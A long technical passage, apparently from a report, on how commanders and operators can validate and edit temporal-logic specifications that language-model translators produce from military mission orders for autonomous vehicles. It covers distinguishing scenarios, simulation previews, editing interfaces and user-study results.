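| Access to computer systems | 46% | 60%, 64% |

The differences for variable names and computer systems could be due to chance. The dates task matters most for validation. None of its candidates was correct, so the right answer was to reject them all. Only 26% of the people who chose from the list did so, compared with about two thirds of those who judged scenarios. Seeing the list made no significant difference to people who judged scenarios, so an operator who can't read formulas may lose little by not seeing it.

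For LTL, 50 people who weren't assumed to know the logic chose among candidate formulas by judging traces of coloured lights. The candidates were correct and incorrect formulas that people trained in LTL had written in earlier studies. The novices reached the correct formula in 56% of cases, while the trained people had written a correct one in 43% and 44% of cases in those studies. Choosing a formula is easier than writing one, so this doesn't show that the novices were better at LTL. Most of their advantage came from one task, "Red is on in exactly one state".

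A success rate of 56% is still low for releasing armed vehicles. The participants were paid volunteers working from someone else's description, but a commander knows the intent first-hand and has more reason to take care.

*Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar benefit for database queries. Eleven non-programmers chose among queries by picking the right result for a tiny database. Their accuracy was 75%, as high as that of the database experts who had written the original answers, while the language model's first choice was right 59% of the time. For a question about the first names of students who own both a cat and a dog, a good test database contains Alice Jones, who owns a dog, and Alice Smith, who owns a cat. A faulty query that matches first names instead of students returns "Alice", when the correct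 result is empty.

Multiple-choice questions may work better still. Barnaby and colleagues' system describes a situation and offers several outcomes. Users answered its questions 38% more accurately than questions that asked them to label examples. The tests used tables, data files and photographs, but the format suits missions: "A threat has crossed Line Bravo and withdrawn. Should the vehicles hold again, continue what they are doing, or do something else?" The "something else" option lets the commander reject all the candidates.

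### Allowing for wrong answers

One wrong answer can eliminate the correct formula if a single answer is enough to remove a candidate. If a commander has an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly, the chance of getting eight in a row right is only 43%. If removing a candidate takes two answers against it, the correct formula survives one mistake, and its chance of surviving eight questions is 81%.

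This protection requires more questions. In the LTL study, people who reached the right formula judged a median of 8 traces with three candidate formulas, 16 with seven and 14 with nine. A formula also needed four votes in favour to be selected.

A second vote is impossible when two formulas differ on only one trace. With only `hold` and `over` as propositions, for example, `hold U over` and `hold W over` differ only on the quiet mission with no threat. PICK then accepts a single vote. An operator could also repeat the question later in different words.

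Zhong and colleagues lower a candidate's probability after an unfavourable answer instead of removing it. They multiply each candidate's probability by the chance of the observed answer if that candidate were right, then rescale the results to sum to 1. Suppose the translator gives the W reading of the Line Bravo order a probability of 60% and the G reading 40%, and the commander rejects the scenario with the withdrawn scout. If answers are right 90% of the time, the weights become 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for W and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for G. The probability of the G reading rises to 0.36/0.42, or 86%, which is enough to justify another question but too low for release.

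The user's verdicts on scenarios are worth keeping when the formula changes. PICK checks every new candidate formula against the earlier verdicts, so a correction that conflicts with one is caught immediately. In Ye and Yin's drone example, corrections replaced a correct altitude formula with one that no flight could satisfy. One stored flight that the user had accepted would have exposed the mistake.

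### What the questions cannot reach

A distinguishing scenario can only separate formulas that someone has generated. If every candidate for "Get to the far bank" is some version of `F bank`, they all allow a route across the firing range, and comparing them will never raise the question of that route. Scenarios written in advance and altered copies of the formulas can raise it, but only if the map shows the firing range or a person thinks to include it.

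Scenarios also leave out most details. The formula allows vehicles that "leave their positions" to go anywhere, but a commander who hears that phrase may picture them chasing the scout. A commander who calls the scenario acceptable on that basis has not approved the vehicles driving home. The operator should state where the vehicles go or ask what the commander imagined. A simulated run of the full plan fills in such details automatically.

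Finally, a scenario that could never happen wastes a question and may confuse the commander. Gavran and colleagues' tool avoids this by building the rules of the robot's world into its search. It also prioritizes short traces in simple surroundings. Roy and Huang's search follows only the moves possible in the simulated setting, which also makes some questions unnecessary. In their taxi setting, "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver" mean the same thing in practice, because the taxi can't deliver a passenger it hasn't picked up.

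The same can happen with waypoints. If the only road leads through waypoints 1, 2 and 3 in that order, and the vehicle starts before waypoint 1, the loose and strict formulas for visiting them "in order" allow the same routes. The operator can skip asking which formula the commander meant, but should ask if engineers open a second road or someone reuses the specification for an aircraft.

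## Previewing the mission in simulation

A mission preview is a simulated run of the planned mission that the operator watches before launch. It is more detailed than a scenario described in a few sentences, because a planner has to choose a route, speed and timetable before the simulation can run.

The order "Get to the far bank" translates to the formula `F bank`. In a preview, the vehicle might turn north towards the shallowest crossing and drive across the firing range. A commander who forgot to mention the range may recognise it on the map and object. Even an expert could not have predicted this route from the formula alone, because the route also depends on the terrain and the vehicle.

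| What the operator sees | What someone has to model | A mistake it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Routes | Terrain, obstacles, starting positions, how the vehicles move | A vehicle crosses the firing range. |
| Timing | Speeds, battery drain, charging | The drones arrive after dawn. |
| Sensor coverage | Camera range and angle, hills that block the view | One approach to the bridge is never in view. |
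| Reactions to events | Threats, messages, weather, breakdowns | The vehicles drive home once a scout has crossed Line Bravo. |

Simulation can also expose physical failures that checks on text miss. *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a robot program that compiled and moved the arm to reachable targets but failed to release the workpiece correctly.

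Even a simple mission takes work to model. *A User Study Evaluation of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime* (Abioye, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) forecasts when a group of delivery drones will finish. Its model divides the area into eight regions and each battery's charge into five levels, with rates for moving, draining and recharging. A program simulates the rest of the mission many times and reports the time by which the drones have a 99% chance of finishing their deliveries. It repeats the calculation with one more drone and one fewer, so the operator can see the effect of adding or removing a drone before doing it.

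### Previews in mission software

*Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots* (Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt, 2024) describes Polaris, a US Naval Research Laboratory system in which the user enters a sequence of goals and a planner works out the actions. A timeline over a map shows the plan, and the user can select an action to see the state of the world after it. Where the plan depends on an event, the user chooses which outcome to view. *SHRIMP* (2026) offers a similar step-by-step view in a physics simulation, where users can also revise the plan.

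Larger systems focus more on having operators approve steps and watch progress. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a system for emergencies at a chemical plant and simulated it with 40 robots. Experts wrote the LTL formulas. A language model breaks each task into steps, which operators can confirm or change. During the mission, the screen shows progress as an automaton and a Gantt chart, which draws each task as a bar on a timeline.

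Eighteen volunteers, three of them with relevant expertise, tried the system. Compared with manual planning, the whole system cut the non-experts' planning time from 101 to 48 seconds and raised the average rating of plan quality from 7.9 to 9.0. The study did not test a simulated preview before launch or whether the displays help operators notice a wrong formula.

The paper's own example suggests that they might not. In simplified notation, one part of the experts' formula is

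`G ((trapped or poisoned) U (rescue and monitor))`

The researchers wanted rescues to come before all other tasks. As printed, the formula requires that, at every step, another rescue is still to come, so a mission in which nobody needs rescuing violates it. In the trial with real robots, rescues still came first because the software schedules tasks from an ordering it extracts from the formula. An operator watching that trial would have had no reason to suspect an error in the formula.

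### What user studies found

Porfirio and his co-authors tested the Polaris preview with 32 volunteers, who had to program a robot to help tidy up after a dinner. The robot had to bring the volunteer a dirty cup and plate to wash, then put them in the cupboard. Seventeen of the volunteers could use the preview and the other 15 could not.

The researchers measured plan quality in three ways, and only one improved significantly with the preview: the number of actions a person would have to take to finish the job. Eight of the 17 people with the preview produced a correct or nearly correct plan, compared with six of the 15 without it. Those who had the preview used it very differently:

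| Use of the preview | People | Average plan score (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked their work or fixed errors with it | 8 | 3.6 |
| Relied on it heavily but could not fix their errors | 2 | 0.5 |
| Never opened it, or opened it without exploring the plan | 4 | 0.75 |
| Unclear | 3 | 0.7 |

These scores don't prove that using the preview properly leads to good plans, because people who were more familiar with robots also made better plans, and the researchers' grouping partly reflects how well people did. But four of the 17 people hardly used the preview, so making one available is not enough. Porfirio and colleagues recommend showing feedback automatically whenever the program changes.

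Abioye and his co-authors tested their forecast online with 180 people, who had to deliver 40 parcels within six minutes on a budget of £2,000 by adding or removing drones. In each of three experiments, 60 people tried two of three versions of the display. The versions showed no forecast, the model's forecast, or a random forecast that always put the finish 200 to 400 seconds away, even if only one parcel remained.

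| Versions compared | Finished in time | Finished in time and within 10% of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast / model's forecast | 29 / 46 | 19 / 35 |
| No forecast / random forecast | 25 / 46 | 19 / 25 |
| Random forecast / model's forecast | 49 / 46 | 26 / 30 |

The random forecast helped people finish in time about as much as the real one. It often indicated that they would be late, so they added drones, which raised the cost per delivery. They used 6.5 drones on average, compared with 5.6 without a forecast. Better mission results are therefore weak evidence that a preview is accurate or that operators understand it. The displays with forecasts also showed the cost of adding a drone, and that information alone may have helped.

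Neither study asked people to find a planted error in a specification. A direct test would give operators a mix of right and wrong specifications and count how many wrong ones they approve with and without a preview.

### A preview that hides an ordering error

A preview shows only one or a few of the courses of events that the formula permits. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) notes that there are often many equally good ways to do a task, and that people may find it hard to generalise from one or a few of them. Planners also usually return the most efficient plan rather than a random one, and that plan can look right for reasons unrelated to the specification.

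The loose formula for visiting three waypoints in order, `F (w1 and F (w2 and F w3))`, shows how. Suppose the waypoints lie on a straight line, 10, 20 and 30 km from the launch point. A drone must switch on a jammer at waypoint 1 before it comes within 2 km of waypoint 2, where there is an enemy radar. Let w2 be true anywhere within 2 km of waypoint 2, and let the drone fly directly over waypoints 1 and 3.

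The shortest permitted route from the launch point is a straight line through waypoints 1, 2 and 3. The operator watches the drone start the jammer before passing the radar, as the commander wanted, and approves the specification.

Then the ground at the launch point turns out to be too soft, so the unit moves to a spot 25 km along the line, between waypoints 2 and 3.

| Launch point | Formula | Shortest permitted route | Length |
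|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | Loose or strict | 1, 2, 3 | 30 km |
| 25 km | Loose | 2, 1, 2, 3 | 35 km |
| 25 km | Strict | Around the radar to 1, then 2, 3 | 35.6 km |

Waypoint 2 now lies on the way to waypoint 1. The loose formula doesn't require the planner to add 600 metres to the route to avoid the radar, so the drone passes it with the jammer off. The specification was wrong from the start, but the shortest route from the first launch point happened to visit the waypoints in the right order. Running a new preview from the second launch point would show the problem.

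### How many random previews are enough

The operator could watch several previews, each with different conditions, such as the launch point, the wind or the time at which a threat appears. Suppose the vehicles behave wrongly in a share p of the conditions they might meet. If a program picks conditions at random, the chance that n previews all miss the wrong behaviour is

`(1 − p)^n`

With p = 5% and ten previews, this is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or 60%. Bringing it below 5% takes 59 previews.

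| Conditions with the wrong behaviour | Chance that ten previews miss it | Previews needed to bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.2% | 98% | 1,497 |

The last row is realistic because the wrong formulas that passed Roy and Huang's random tests differed from the right one no more often than that.

The table assumes that the operator notices the wrong behaviour whenever it appears. An operator who notices it only half the time needs 119 previews instead of 59. At one minute each, these would take about two hours, and the operator's attention would probably fade long before the end.

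The random conditions also have to include conditions that change what the drone does. If every preview starts from the first launch point, the drone will visit waypoint 1 first in all of them, even if there are a thousand.

### Choosing which runs to show

A program can simulate thousands of runs, more than anyone has time to watch, and select a few to show the operator. To choose them, it needs a measure of which runs are worth seeing.

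STL provides a score called robustness, which measures how far a run is from breaking or satisfying a formula. For `G (height < 152)`, it is the smallest value of 152 minus the drone's height in metres during the run. A drone that climbs to 140 metres scores 12, and one that climbs to 160 scores −8. A negative score means the run breaks the formula. For `F`, the program takes the largest value over time instead of the smallest, and for two conditions joined by "and", it takes the lower of their scores.

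*SPECOLA* (2026), a tool for evaluating robots in simulation, uses these scores to select interesting runs, since nobody can watch hundreds of them. *Finding Needles in Haystack* (2023) explains that a numerical score also lets a program search for runs that break a specification. The program can change the conditions slightly, keep the changes that lower the score, and repeat.

When the search is used for validation, it needs measures that don't come from the specification as well as the formula, because the formula itself may be wrong. For example, a route across the firing range can score very well under `F bank`, which does not include the range. The search could also look for the permitted run that comes closest to friendly troops, spends longest in enemy view or enters the greatest number of restricted areas on the map.

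Another useful choice is the permitted run that differs most from the one already shown. It resembles a distinguishing scenario, but needs only one formula:

1. The planner finds the cheapest run, and the operator watches it.
2. Someone chooses a measure of difference, such as the order in which the vehicles first reach each place.
3. The planner searches for a run that satisfies the formula, stays within a cost limit and differs as much as possible from the first run.
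4. The operator watches the new run. If it is unacceptable, the formula is too loose.

The cost limit keeps the search from returning absurd runs, such as a drone circling for hours, but if it is too tight, the search misses real errors. From the first launch point, the shortest route that enters radar range before reaching waypoint 1 is 46 km, compared with 30 km for the lowest-cost route. A limit set 20% above the lowest cost would exclude the 46 km route.

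Varying the conditions finds the error without a cost limit. Suppose a program plans the cheapest route from launch points every 5 km between 0 and 40 km and groups the routes by the order in which they pass the waypoints. The nine routes fall into three groups:

| Launch points | Order |
|---|---|
| 0, 5, 10 and 15 km | 1, 2, 3 |
| 20 and 25 km | 2, 1, 2, 3 |
| 30, 35 and 40 km | 3, 2, 1, 2, 3 |

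The operator watches one preview from each group, and two of the three show the drone passing the radar too early. Showing runs in pairs may make the differences easier to see. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) uses this format, with short clips of two robots heading for the same goal.

A program can also select moments within a run. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, looked for situations in which the choice of action matters most. They trained driving programs by trial and error. Such a program estimates a value Q for each action, which is the total reward it expects to follow. A situation is critical if

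`Q of the best action − average Q of all actions > threshold`

The difference is small on an empty road, where most actions turn out about equally well, and large when the car ahead brakes hard.

Sixty people compared two driving programs, one of which failed in some simple traffic situations. Some saw each program in ten critical situations, some saw it in random situations, and some watched it drive for a minute. Only those who saw the critical situations chose to take control from the worse program significantly more often than from the better one. However, they were also less inclined than the others to take control from either program, so well-chosen examples can increase trust even in a flawed system.

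In an earlier experiment, Huang and colleagues told 72 people about a program that played Pong, a simple table-tennis video game. People who saw the program make a wrong move in a critical situation trusted it much less. Others saw examples that left out one kind of critical situation, a sign that the program did not recognise it as important, but their trust ratings were not significantly lower. Each group had only about 12 people, so a small effect could have gone undetected. The result still suggests that an operator will notice a wrong turn in a preview more easily than they will notice that none of the previews include a threat.

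Operators can ask for what is missing if the software lets them. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes one such system, the driving-agent query tool mentioned earlier. The user picks conditions from menus, such as a car that starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4, and the system searches a library of recorded clips for matches. In a debugging task, people with some knowledge of AI did better with this tool than with a fixed set of clips. For the Line Bravo order, an operator could ask for runs in which a threat crosses the line and withdraws. If the search finds nothing, the event may be impossible, or the library may not contain it.

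*ASQ-IT* (2023), an earlier paper on the driving tool, reports that users mostly said they wanted to see critical situations, such as obstacles, merging lanes and emergency vehicles. A mission version could offer a standard menu of such events, including a blocked road, a lost vehicle and a broken radio link.

### Mistakes shared by the preview and the specification

The preview usually uses the same map, names and assumptions as the planner, so it repeats any mistakes in them. Suppose the translator turns "the old mill" into `mill_2`, the wrong building. If the preview labels that building with the commander's words, the operator sees the vehicles search "the old mill" and approves the mission. A recent aerial photograph and labels from a separate map would give the operator a chance to notice the error.

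Porfirio and colleagues describe how such a mistake could arise in their tidying task. If a participant forgot to have the robot wait until the clean dishes were on the drying rack, the plan would assume that the dishes were still on the countertop. A preview based on that assumption would show the robot putting them away without trouble. The real robot would not find a dish on the countertop and would stop unless the participant put the dish back.

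Simplifications in the model can hide problems too. Abioye and colleagues assumed perfect communication and removed random drone failures from their model to spare participants the stress of losing drones. Chen and colleagues also assume continuous communication, and they acknowledge that current robots can't reliably perform some actions in their plans, such as fetching water. A preview built on these assumptions would show every robot receiving its orders and carrying them out. Under the Orchestrator guidance, however, communications are expected to be intermittent.

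Independent information reduces the overlap. An intelligence officer who has not seen the specification can choose where threats appear, and engineers can compare simulated flights with recorded ones. *PerceptTwin* (2026) builds its simulated scenes from a robot's camera data, which could reveal a wall that is missing from the map. A camera may not reveal a firing range, which can look like any other open ground. If the range is also missing from the map, the preview will show a vehicle crossing an empty field, so the officer in charge of the range should also watch.

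## Letting the operator edit the specification

An operator who finds a mistake in a preview or other check still has to correct the specification, either by rewriting the formula or by using an interface that changes it for them.

| Way of editing | What the operator sees | What the operator has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the formula | Symbols | Temporal logic |
| Changing pieces of it | Phrases from the order, each beside its part of the formula | Enough logic to correct a short fragment |
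| Filling in a template | Named patterns with blanks for places and events | What each pattern allows |
| Writing structured English | A sentence with fixed fields, with the formula and an explanation beside it | A small vocabulary with exact meanings |
| Choosing a play | Named manoeuvres with a few settings | The unit's plays |
| Drawing on a map | Zones, routes and labelled places | What each zone does |
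| Restating the order | The order, with a description or preview of the result | Almost nothing |

The methods lower in the table generally take less training, but they leave more of the formula's exact meaning to software.

### Changing the formula or pieces of it

Direct editing is the most exact method. The operator can correct `hold U over`, the mistranslated Line Bravo order, by replacing U with W and changing nothing else. But the operator has to know LTL well enough to see the problem, and people make more mistakes writing formulas than reading them.

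Brackets are easy to get wrong. By the usual convention, G applies only to what comes directly after it, so `G radar implies not valley` means `(G radar) implies (not valley)`. That formula restricts the vehicles only at the first step, and only if the radar stays on forever. The operator needs `G (radar implies not valley)` to keep the vehicles out of the valley whenever the radar is on. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) omits the same brackets in an example written to teach a language model LTL.

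Cosler and colleagues built an early tool on the 2022 version of the language model Codex that lets the user correct a formula piece by piece. It lists phrases from the sentence next to the formula fragments it produced from them, with a confidence score and a menu of alternatives. Suppose the order is "Whenever the radar is on, the jammer is on as well", and the tool writes `G (radar and jammer)`, which requires both to be on all the time. The operator changes the fragment for "the jammer is on as well" to `implies jammer`, and the tool then produces `G (radar implies jammer)`. Cosler and colleagues made this correction with the letters a and b instead of radar and jammer.

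The researchers tested the tool on 36 sentences that five experts had written to be difficult. It translated 16 correctly at the first attempt. The researchers corrected another 15 by editing pieces for up to three rounds, and had to translate the other five by hand. They made the edits themselves and knew what each sentence was supposed to mean, so the result doesn't show that an operator would find the faulty piece. For two of the five hardest sentences, even the printed reference formula looks wrong. One sentence begins "a must always hold", but its formula requires only that a be true twice in a row at some point.

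When the operator edits a piece, the tool passes the edited pieces to the language model, which writes the whole formula again, so the rest of the formula can change too. Even correct pieces don't guarantee a correct formula. In another test, the researchers took 11 sentences that Codex had translated correctly and a weaker model, Bloom, had not. When they gave Bloom the pieces from Codex, it still got seven of the 11 wrong.

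### Templates

With a template, the operator picks a formula that specialists have already tested and fills in the blanks. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known catalogue for robots. Most of its 22 patterns come from 245 mission requirements in robotics papers. The researchers inspected the formulas by hand and tested them with a model checker and a simulator in 12 randomly generated buildings.

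The catalogue separates the two meanings of "in order" from the waypoint example into "sequenced visit", the loose formula, and "ordered visit", the strict one. An operator whose vehicle must start a jammer at waypoint 1 can correct the specification by switching from one to the other. The catalogue also gives example traces for each pattern, such as the route 1, 3, 1, 2, 3, which "ordered visit" forbids.

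Menghi and colleagues checked how much of real robot programming the patterns cover. The patterns could express 370 of 436 requirements written in ordinary language and generate 1,154 of 1,251 existing formulas, or 92%. The 92% figure is generous, because the researchers extended the catalogue after seeing formulas that didn't fit. In the largest collection, only 424 of 1,216 formulas matched the patterns at first.

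A template fixes what the formula means, but people may still disagree about which template to use. Two of the researchers who had written the catalogue independently chose patterns for each requirement. They chose different patterns for 156 of the 268 requirements (58%) that neither of them found ambiguous.

Pattern names can mislead too. The "wait" pattern has the robot stay in place until something happens, and its formula uses U, so an operator who fills it in for the Line Bravo order gets the mistranslation `hold U over`. "Lower restricted avoidance" requires vehicles to go to a place at least a given number of times, though its name suggests keeping them out.

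### Structured English

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) accepts sentences in a restricted form of English and translates them into formulas by fixed rules. According to *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), engineers have used it for aerospace, robotics and medical devices, and it can simulate requirements and check whether they are realizable. A sentence has up to seven fields: when the requirement applies, what triggers it, which component it concerns, the word "shall", a probability, the timing and the required response.

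Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, describe the current language. It distinguishes "when", which triggers a rule at the moment a condition becomes true, from "whenever", which triggers it at every step while the condition is true. If the writer gives no timing, FRET assumes "eventually". The order to stay out of the valley whenever the radar is on shows how much depends on these words:

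| Sentence, slightly simplified | What it requires |
|---|---|
| When radar, the vehicle shall satisfy not valley. | Each time the radar comes on, the vehicle must be outside the valley then or at some later step. |
| When radar, the vehicle shall immediately satisfy not valley. | The vehicle must be outside at the step when the radar comes on, and may enter at the next. |
| When radar, the vehicle shall always satisfy not valley. | Once the radar has come on, the vehicle must stay out for good, even after it goes off. |
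| Whenever radar, the vehicle shall immediately satisfy not valley. | The vehicle must be outside at every step at which the radar is on. |

Only the last sentence matches the order. An operator who started with the first and added "always" would probably feel sure they had solved the problem.

FRET's language could express 334 of 391 requirements from research papers, a public benchmark and an aviation company. That total excludes requirements that the underlying logic can't express. Time windows have to start immediately, so FRET can't directly express "between 10 and 20 minutes after launch", which is a gap that matters for missions.

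In the industrial test, Mavridou and colleagues spent about 30 hours with the company discussing whether the formulas for 21 requirements matched their intended meaning, or almost an hour and a half per requirement. The company's staff, who knew formal logic, called the learning period short but said that conditions and modes require more than a novice's intuition. They also said that the simulator and the written explanations helped. Numbers still need checking. In one published requirement, the probability is "greater than 0.99%" in ordinary English but greater than 0.9999 in structured English.

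One advantage of fixed rules is that specialists can test them once for everyone. While testing theirs automatically, the researchers found an error in rules that apply during a particular mode. If the mode never ended, the formula imposed no restriction. They write that manual inspection could easily have missed the error. Undetected, it would have affected every user who wrote such a rule.

### Plays, maps and restated orders

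A play is a standard manoeuvre that operators call by name, as in American football. *HyCIRCA* (Goldman, Bryce and colleagues, 2018), a report for the US Air Force, describes an older system of this kind. Its Playbook interface takes high-level goals for a group of vehicles, and software translates the goals and constraints into temporal logic. The report evaluates the planning and verification software, not how well operators use the plays.

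Suppose a unit has a play called "watch", with settings for the place, the vehicles and the event that ends the task. If the drones at the river crossing should also leave at dawn, the operator changes the ending event from "relief" to "relief or dawn", and the formula becomes `watch W (relieved or dawn)`. Problems arise when no play fits and the operator picks the nearest one, or when a play includes something the operator has forgotten, such as flying home afterwards.

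A map is the natural place to correct locations. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes LIMP, a system that links phrases in an instruction to places, and recommends inspecting the map of these links as well as the translation. If "the old mill" is linked to the wrong building, the operator can move the marker without changing the formula. The operator can also draw a zone around the firing range and mark it "keep out", which adds `G (not range)`. Timing is harder to draw, although Tumova and colleagues mention a 2013 graphical interface for LTL missions.

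Changing a zone affects every rule that uses it. Suppose one rule keeps the vehicles out of the valley while the radar is on, and another, `F (valley and photo)`, requires a photograph taken inside it. If the operator enlarges the zone to include a side valley, the first rule becomes stricter and the second looser, because a photograph from the side valley now counts.

Restating the order takes the least training. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), 12 people watched a simulated robot arm move in the wrong way and typed corrections in their own words. By the end of the corrections, the system had learned the preferences they were trying to teach, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. But the researchers had told them the preference in advance and showed them the desired path next to the wrong one. A commander has no such path to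 compare with, and this system adjusts learned preferences rather than a logical formula.

Restating also puts the whole formula at risk again, as happened to the drone's altitude formula in Ye and Yin's experiment.

### What user studies found

*U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests an interface in which people type rules for a plan and label each one hard or soft. A language model translates the hard rules into LTL, and the user reads them back in plain language. A user who disagrees with a translation deletes the rule and types it again. A model checker then tests plans against the hard rules, while another language model rates how well they meet the soft ones. In one case, the translator mistranslated a rule about giving the cook a snack while cooking as `F snack_given`, which allows the snack at any time, instead of `F (cooking_active and snack_given)`.

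Twelve people planned a holiday, a wedding or a dinner with four versions of the system. They found the full version more useful and satisfying than one with only hard rules, and they made fewer changes with the latter. Each model check took about three minutes and the rules allowed no compromise, so people felt less motivated to refine them. The smaller number of changes therefore doesn't show that their plans needed less correction. The study measured opinions and the number of changes, not whether the final rules matched what people wanted.

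Lee and colleagues chose two labels because users of an earlier version didn't know what to do with a numerical slider for strictness. But with the labels, five of the 12 people moved a preference to the hard rules after a plan didn't satisfy it. If an operator does this with "conserve battery", the planner may later report that a sensible mission is impossible.

The chemical-plant system by Chen and colleagues let operators confirm text, drag tasks into place and mark regions to explore. Experts used these controls more often than non-experts (1.1 versus 0.3 interactions on average) and produced better-rated plans (9.8 versus 9.0), but only three experts took part. In a separate test, removing human verification lowered the plan rating from 9.8 to 5.9. Operators can therefore contribute a lot by editing plans, but specialists had already written this system's formulas.

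These studies used different tasks and measures, so we can't tell from them which interface is best. It makes sense to combine the interfaces, using a map for places, templates or structured English for timing, and restated orders for whatever is left.

### Showing what an edit changes

Suppose the order is "Get to the aid post, stay off the main road, and keep radio silence until you arrive." The specification is

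`F aid_post and G (not road) and (silent W aid_post)`

The operator adds that the vehicle may use the main road once it has reached the aid post. The translator writes the whole formula again:

`((not road) U aid_post) and G silent`

Comparing the text of the two formulas is misleading. Removing `F aid_post` loses nothing, because the U formula already requires the vehicle to reach the aid post. Replacing `silent W aid_post` with `G silent` forbids the vehicle to use its radio for the rest of the mission, though it looks like a small simplification.

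After an operator edits a formula, a program can show how the change affects behaviour by searching for distinguishing scenarios. A trace that satisfies `new and not old` is newly allowed, and one that satisfies `old and not new` is newly forbidden.

| | Course of events |
|---|---|
| Newly allowed | The vehicle reaches the aid post off the road, then drives home along the main road. It never uses its radio. |
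| Newly forbidden | The vehicle reaches the aid post off the road, reports its arrival by radio and stays there. |

The operator asked for the first change and can see at once that the second is a mistake.

One pair of traces may not show every change, so the program should also compare the formulas clause by clause. An old clause is no longer required if some trace satisfies the new formula but breaks that clause. In this example, only `G (not road)` is no longer required. A new clause adds a requirement if some trace satisfies the old formula but breaks the new clause, and only `G silent` does so here.

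Moving a boundary on the map leaves the formula's text unchanged. The program therefore has to treat the old and new zones as different propositions, such as `valley_old` and `valley_new`, before it compares the formulas.

### Which checks to repeat

The comparison also determines which earlier results still hold. If the program finds a newly allowed trace and no newly forbidden one, the edit has only loosened the specification, and if it finds the reverse, the edit has only tightened it.

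| Earlier result | After loosening | After tightening |
|---|---|---|
| The specification is satisfiable, realizable and physically feasible. | still holds | repeat |
| The existing plan satisfies it. | still holds | repeat |
| It allows the scenarios the commander accepted. | still holds | repeat |
| It forbids the scenarios the commander rejected. | repeat | still holds |
| No rule passes only because its trigger never occurs. | repeat | repeat |
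| The plain-language description matches the order and intent. | repeat | repeat |
| The preview looks right. | repeat | repeat |

The preview needs repeating even after an edit that only loosens the specification, because the planner may now find a better route. An edit that both loosens and tightens the specification, like the one above, requires repeating every check, as does a change to the map or to the meaning of a proposition.

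Software can run most of these checks, including the stored scenarios, without the operator. A person needs to review the description and the preview, and should read the description of the whole specification. In the aid-post example, a description of the road clause alone would have looked right.

### Deleting a constraint to get a plan

Suppose the order is to reach the far bank within ten minutes and stay off the firing range, but the only route that is fast enough crosses the range. The planner reports that the mission is impossible. Allowing 14 minutes might fix this, but deleting `G (not range)` is quicker. If the operator deletes it, the planner finds a plan that crosses the range, and the model checker approves it.

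Deleting part of a specification can turn a failure into a pass. In an experiment by Menghi and colleagues, four of the ten test missions failed the model check in all 12 buildings. After the researchers removed one pattern from each, the missions passed in two to four buildings. They did this to test their formulas, but an operator in a hurry could delete a pattern just to get a pass.

The drone system by Ping and colleagues, which repairs specifications that no flight can satisfy, prevents this for safety constraints. A solver finds the parts of the formula that conflict and calculates how far to relax them. A language model chooses what to relax, but the system never offers it obstacles or no-fly zones as options.

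### Who may change which clause

The same approach could work for human operators. A higher headquarters would lock certain clauses, such as restricted zones and engagement limits, and the operator could edit everything else. After every edit, software would join the locked clauses to the operator's formula with "and". If the combined formula were impossible to satisfy, the operator would have to change something else or ask for permission.

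The lock has to cover definitions as well as formulas. `G (not range)` gives no protection if the operator can shrink the range on the map, and `(not engage) W authorised` gives none if the operator can set `authorised` to true.

The case for letting operators edit everything is that they know the situation. The range may have stopped firing an hour ago, and the only quick way to a wounded soldier may lead across it. A distant headquarters may not know this, and if the radio link is down, the operator can't ask. A locked clause can also be wrong from the start, for instance if someone entered the wrong coordinates for the zone. If the operator can't correct an obvious mistake, people may blame the operator for someone else's decision.

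The case for locking constraints is that the operator often doesn't know why they exist. An area that looks empty may be off limits because another unit is about to fire into it. The operator is also under the most pressure to produce a plan, and deleting a constraint is the easiest way to do that. Locking may cause a delay, but a delay can often be remedied, unlike a mistake about an engagement limit.

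Locking makes sense for the few clauses where a mistake would be irreversible and someone other than the operator has the relevant information. Headquarters can make locking less restrictive by writing exceptions into the clause in advance. For example, `G (range implies cleared)` lets vehicles onto the range only while the range officer has cleared them. The officer should clear them for a fixed period long enough to cross. If clearance could end without warning, a vehicle halfway across would break the rule however it moved, and a realizability check would reject any mission that requires crossing the range.

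## Deciding whether a specification may be released for execution

When the editing is finished, the commander, the operator or another officer has to decide whether the vehicles may act on the specification. The approver will never have a proof that the formula matches the commander's intent, but can realistically aim to know, for each way the formula could be wrong, which check would probably have exposed the error and whether anyone carried it out.

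### Which checks find which errors

In the table, "yes" means that a check usually exposes the error if people do it carefully, "some" means that the result depends on the case, and "no" means that the check almost always misses the error. "Description" means the back-translation, and the automatic checks include comparison with a second translation. The ratings are judgments based on how the checks work and on the experiments described earlier, not measured rates.

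| Error | Questions before translation | Automatic checks | Description | Scenarios | Preview | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong operator, scope or order | no | some | some | yes | some | Computed scenarios show the difference in behaviour, while a description of the wrong formula may sound right. |
| Wrong number or unit | no | some | yes | some | some | A description that gives units puts the number in plain view. |
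| Wrong place or object | no | some | some | no | yes | Descriptions and scenarios may repeat the commander's name for the wrong building. A preview on an independent map shows where it is. |
| Omitted clause | no | some | yes | some | some | Part of the order has no counterpart in the description. |
| Added assumption | no | some | yes | some | some | Part of the description has no counterpart in the order. |
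| Ambiguous order | some | some | some | yes | some | A scenario can separate two readings if the software has a formula for each. |
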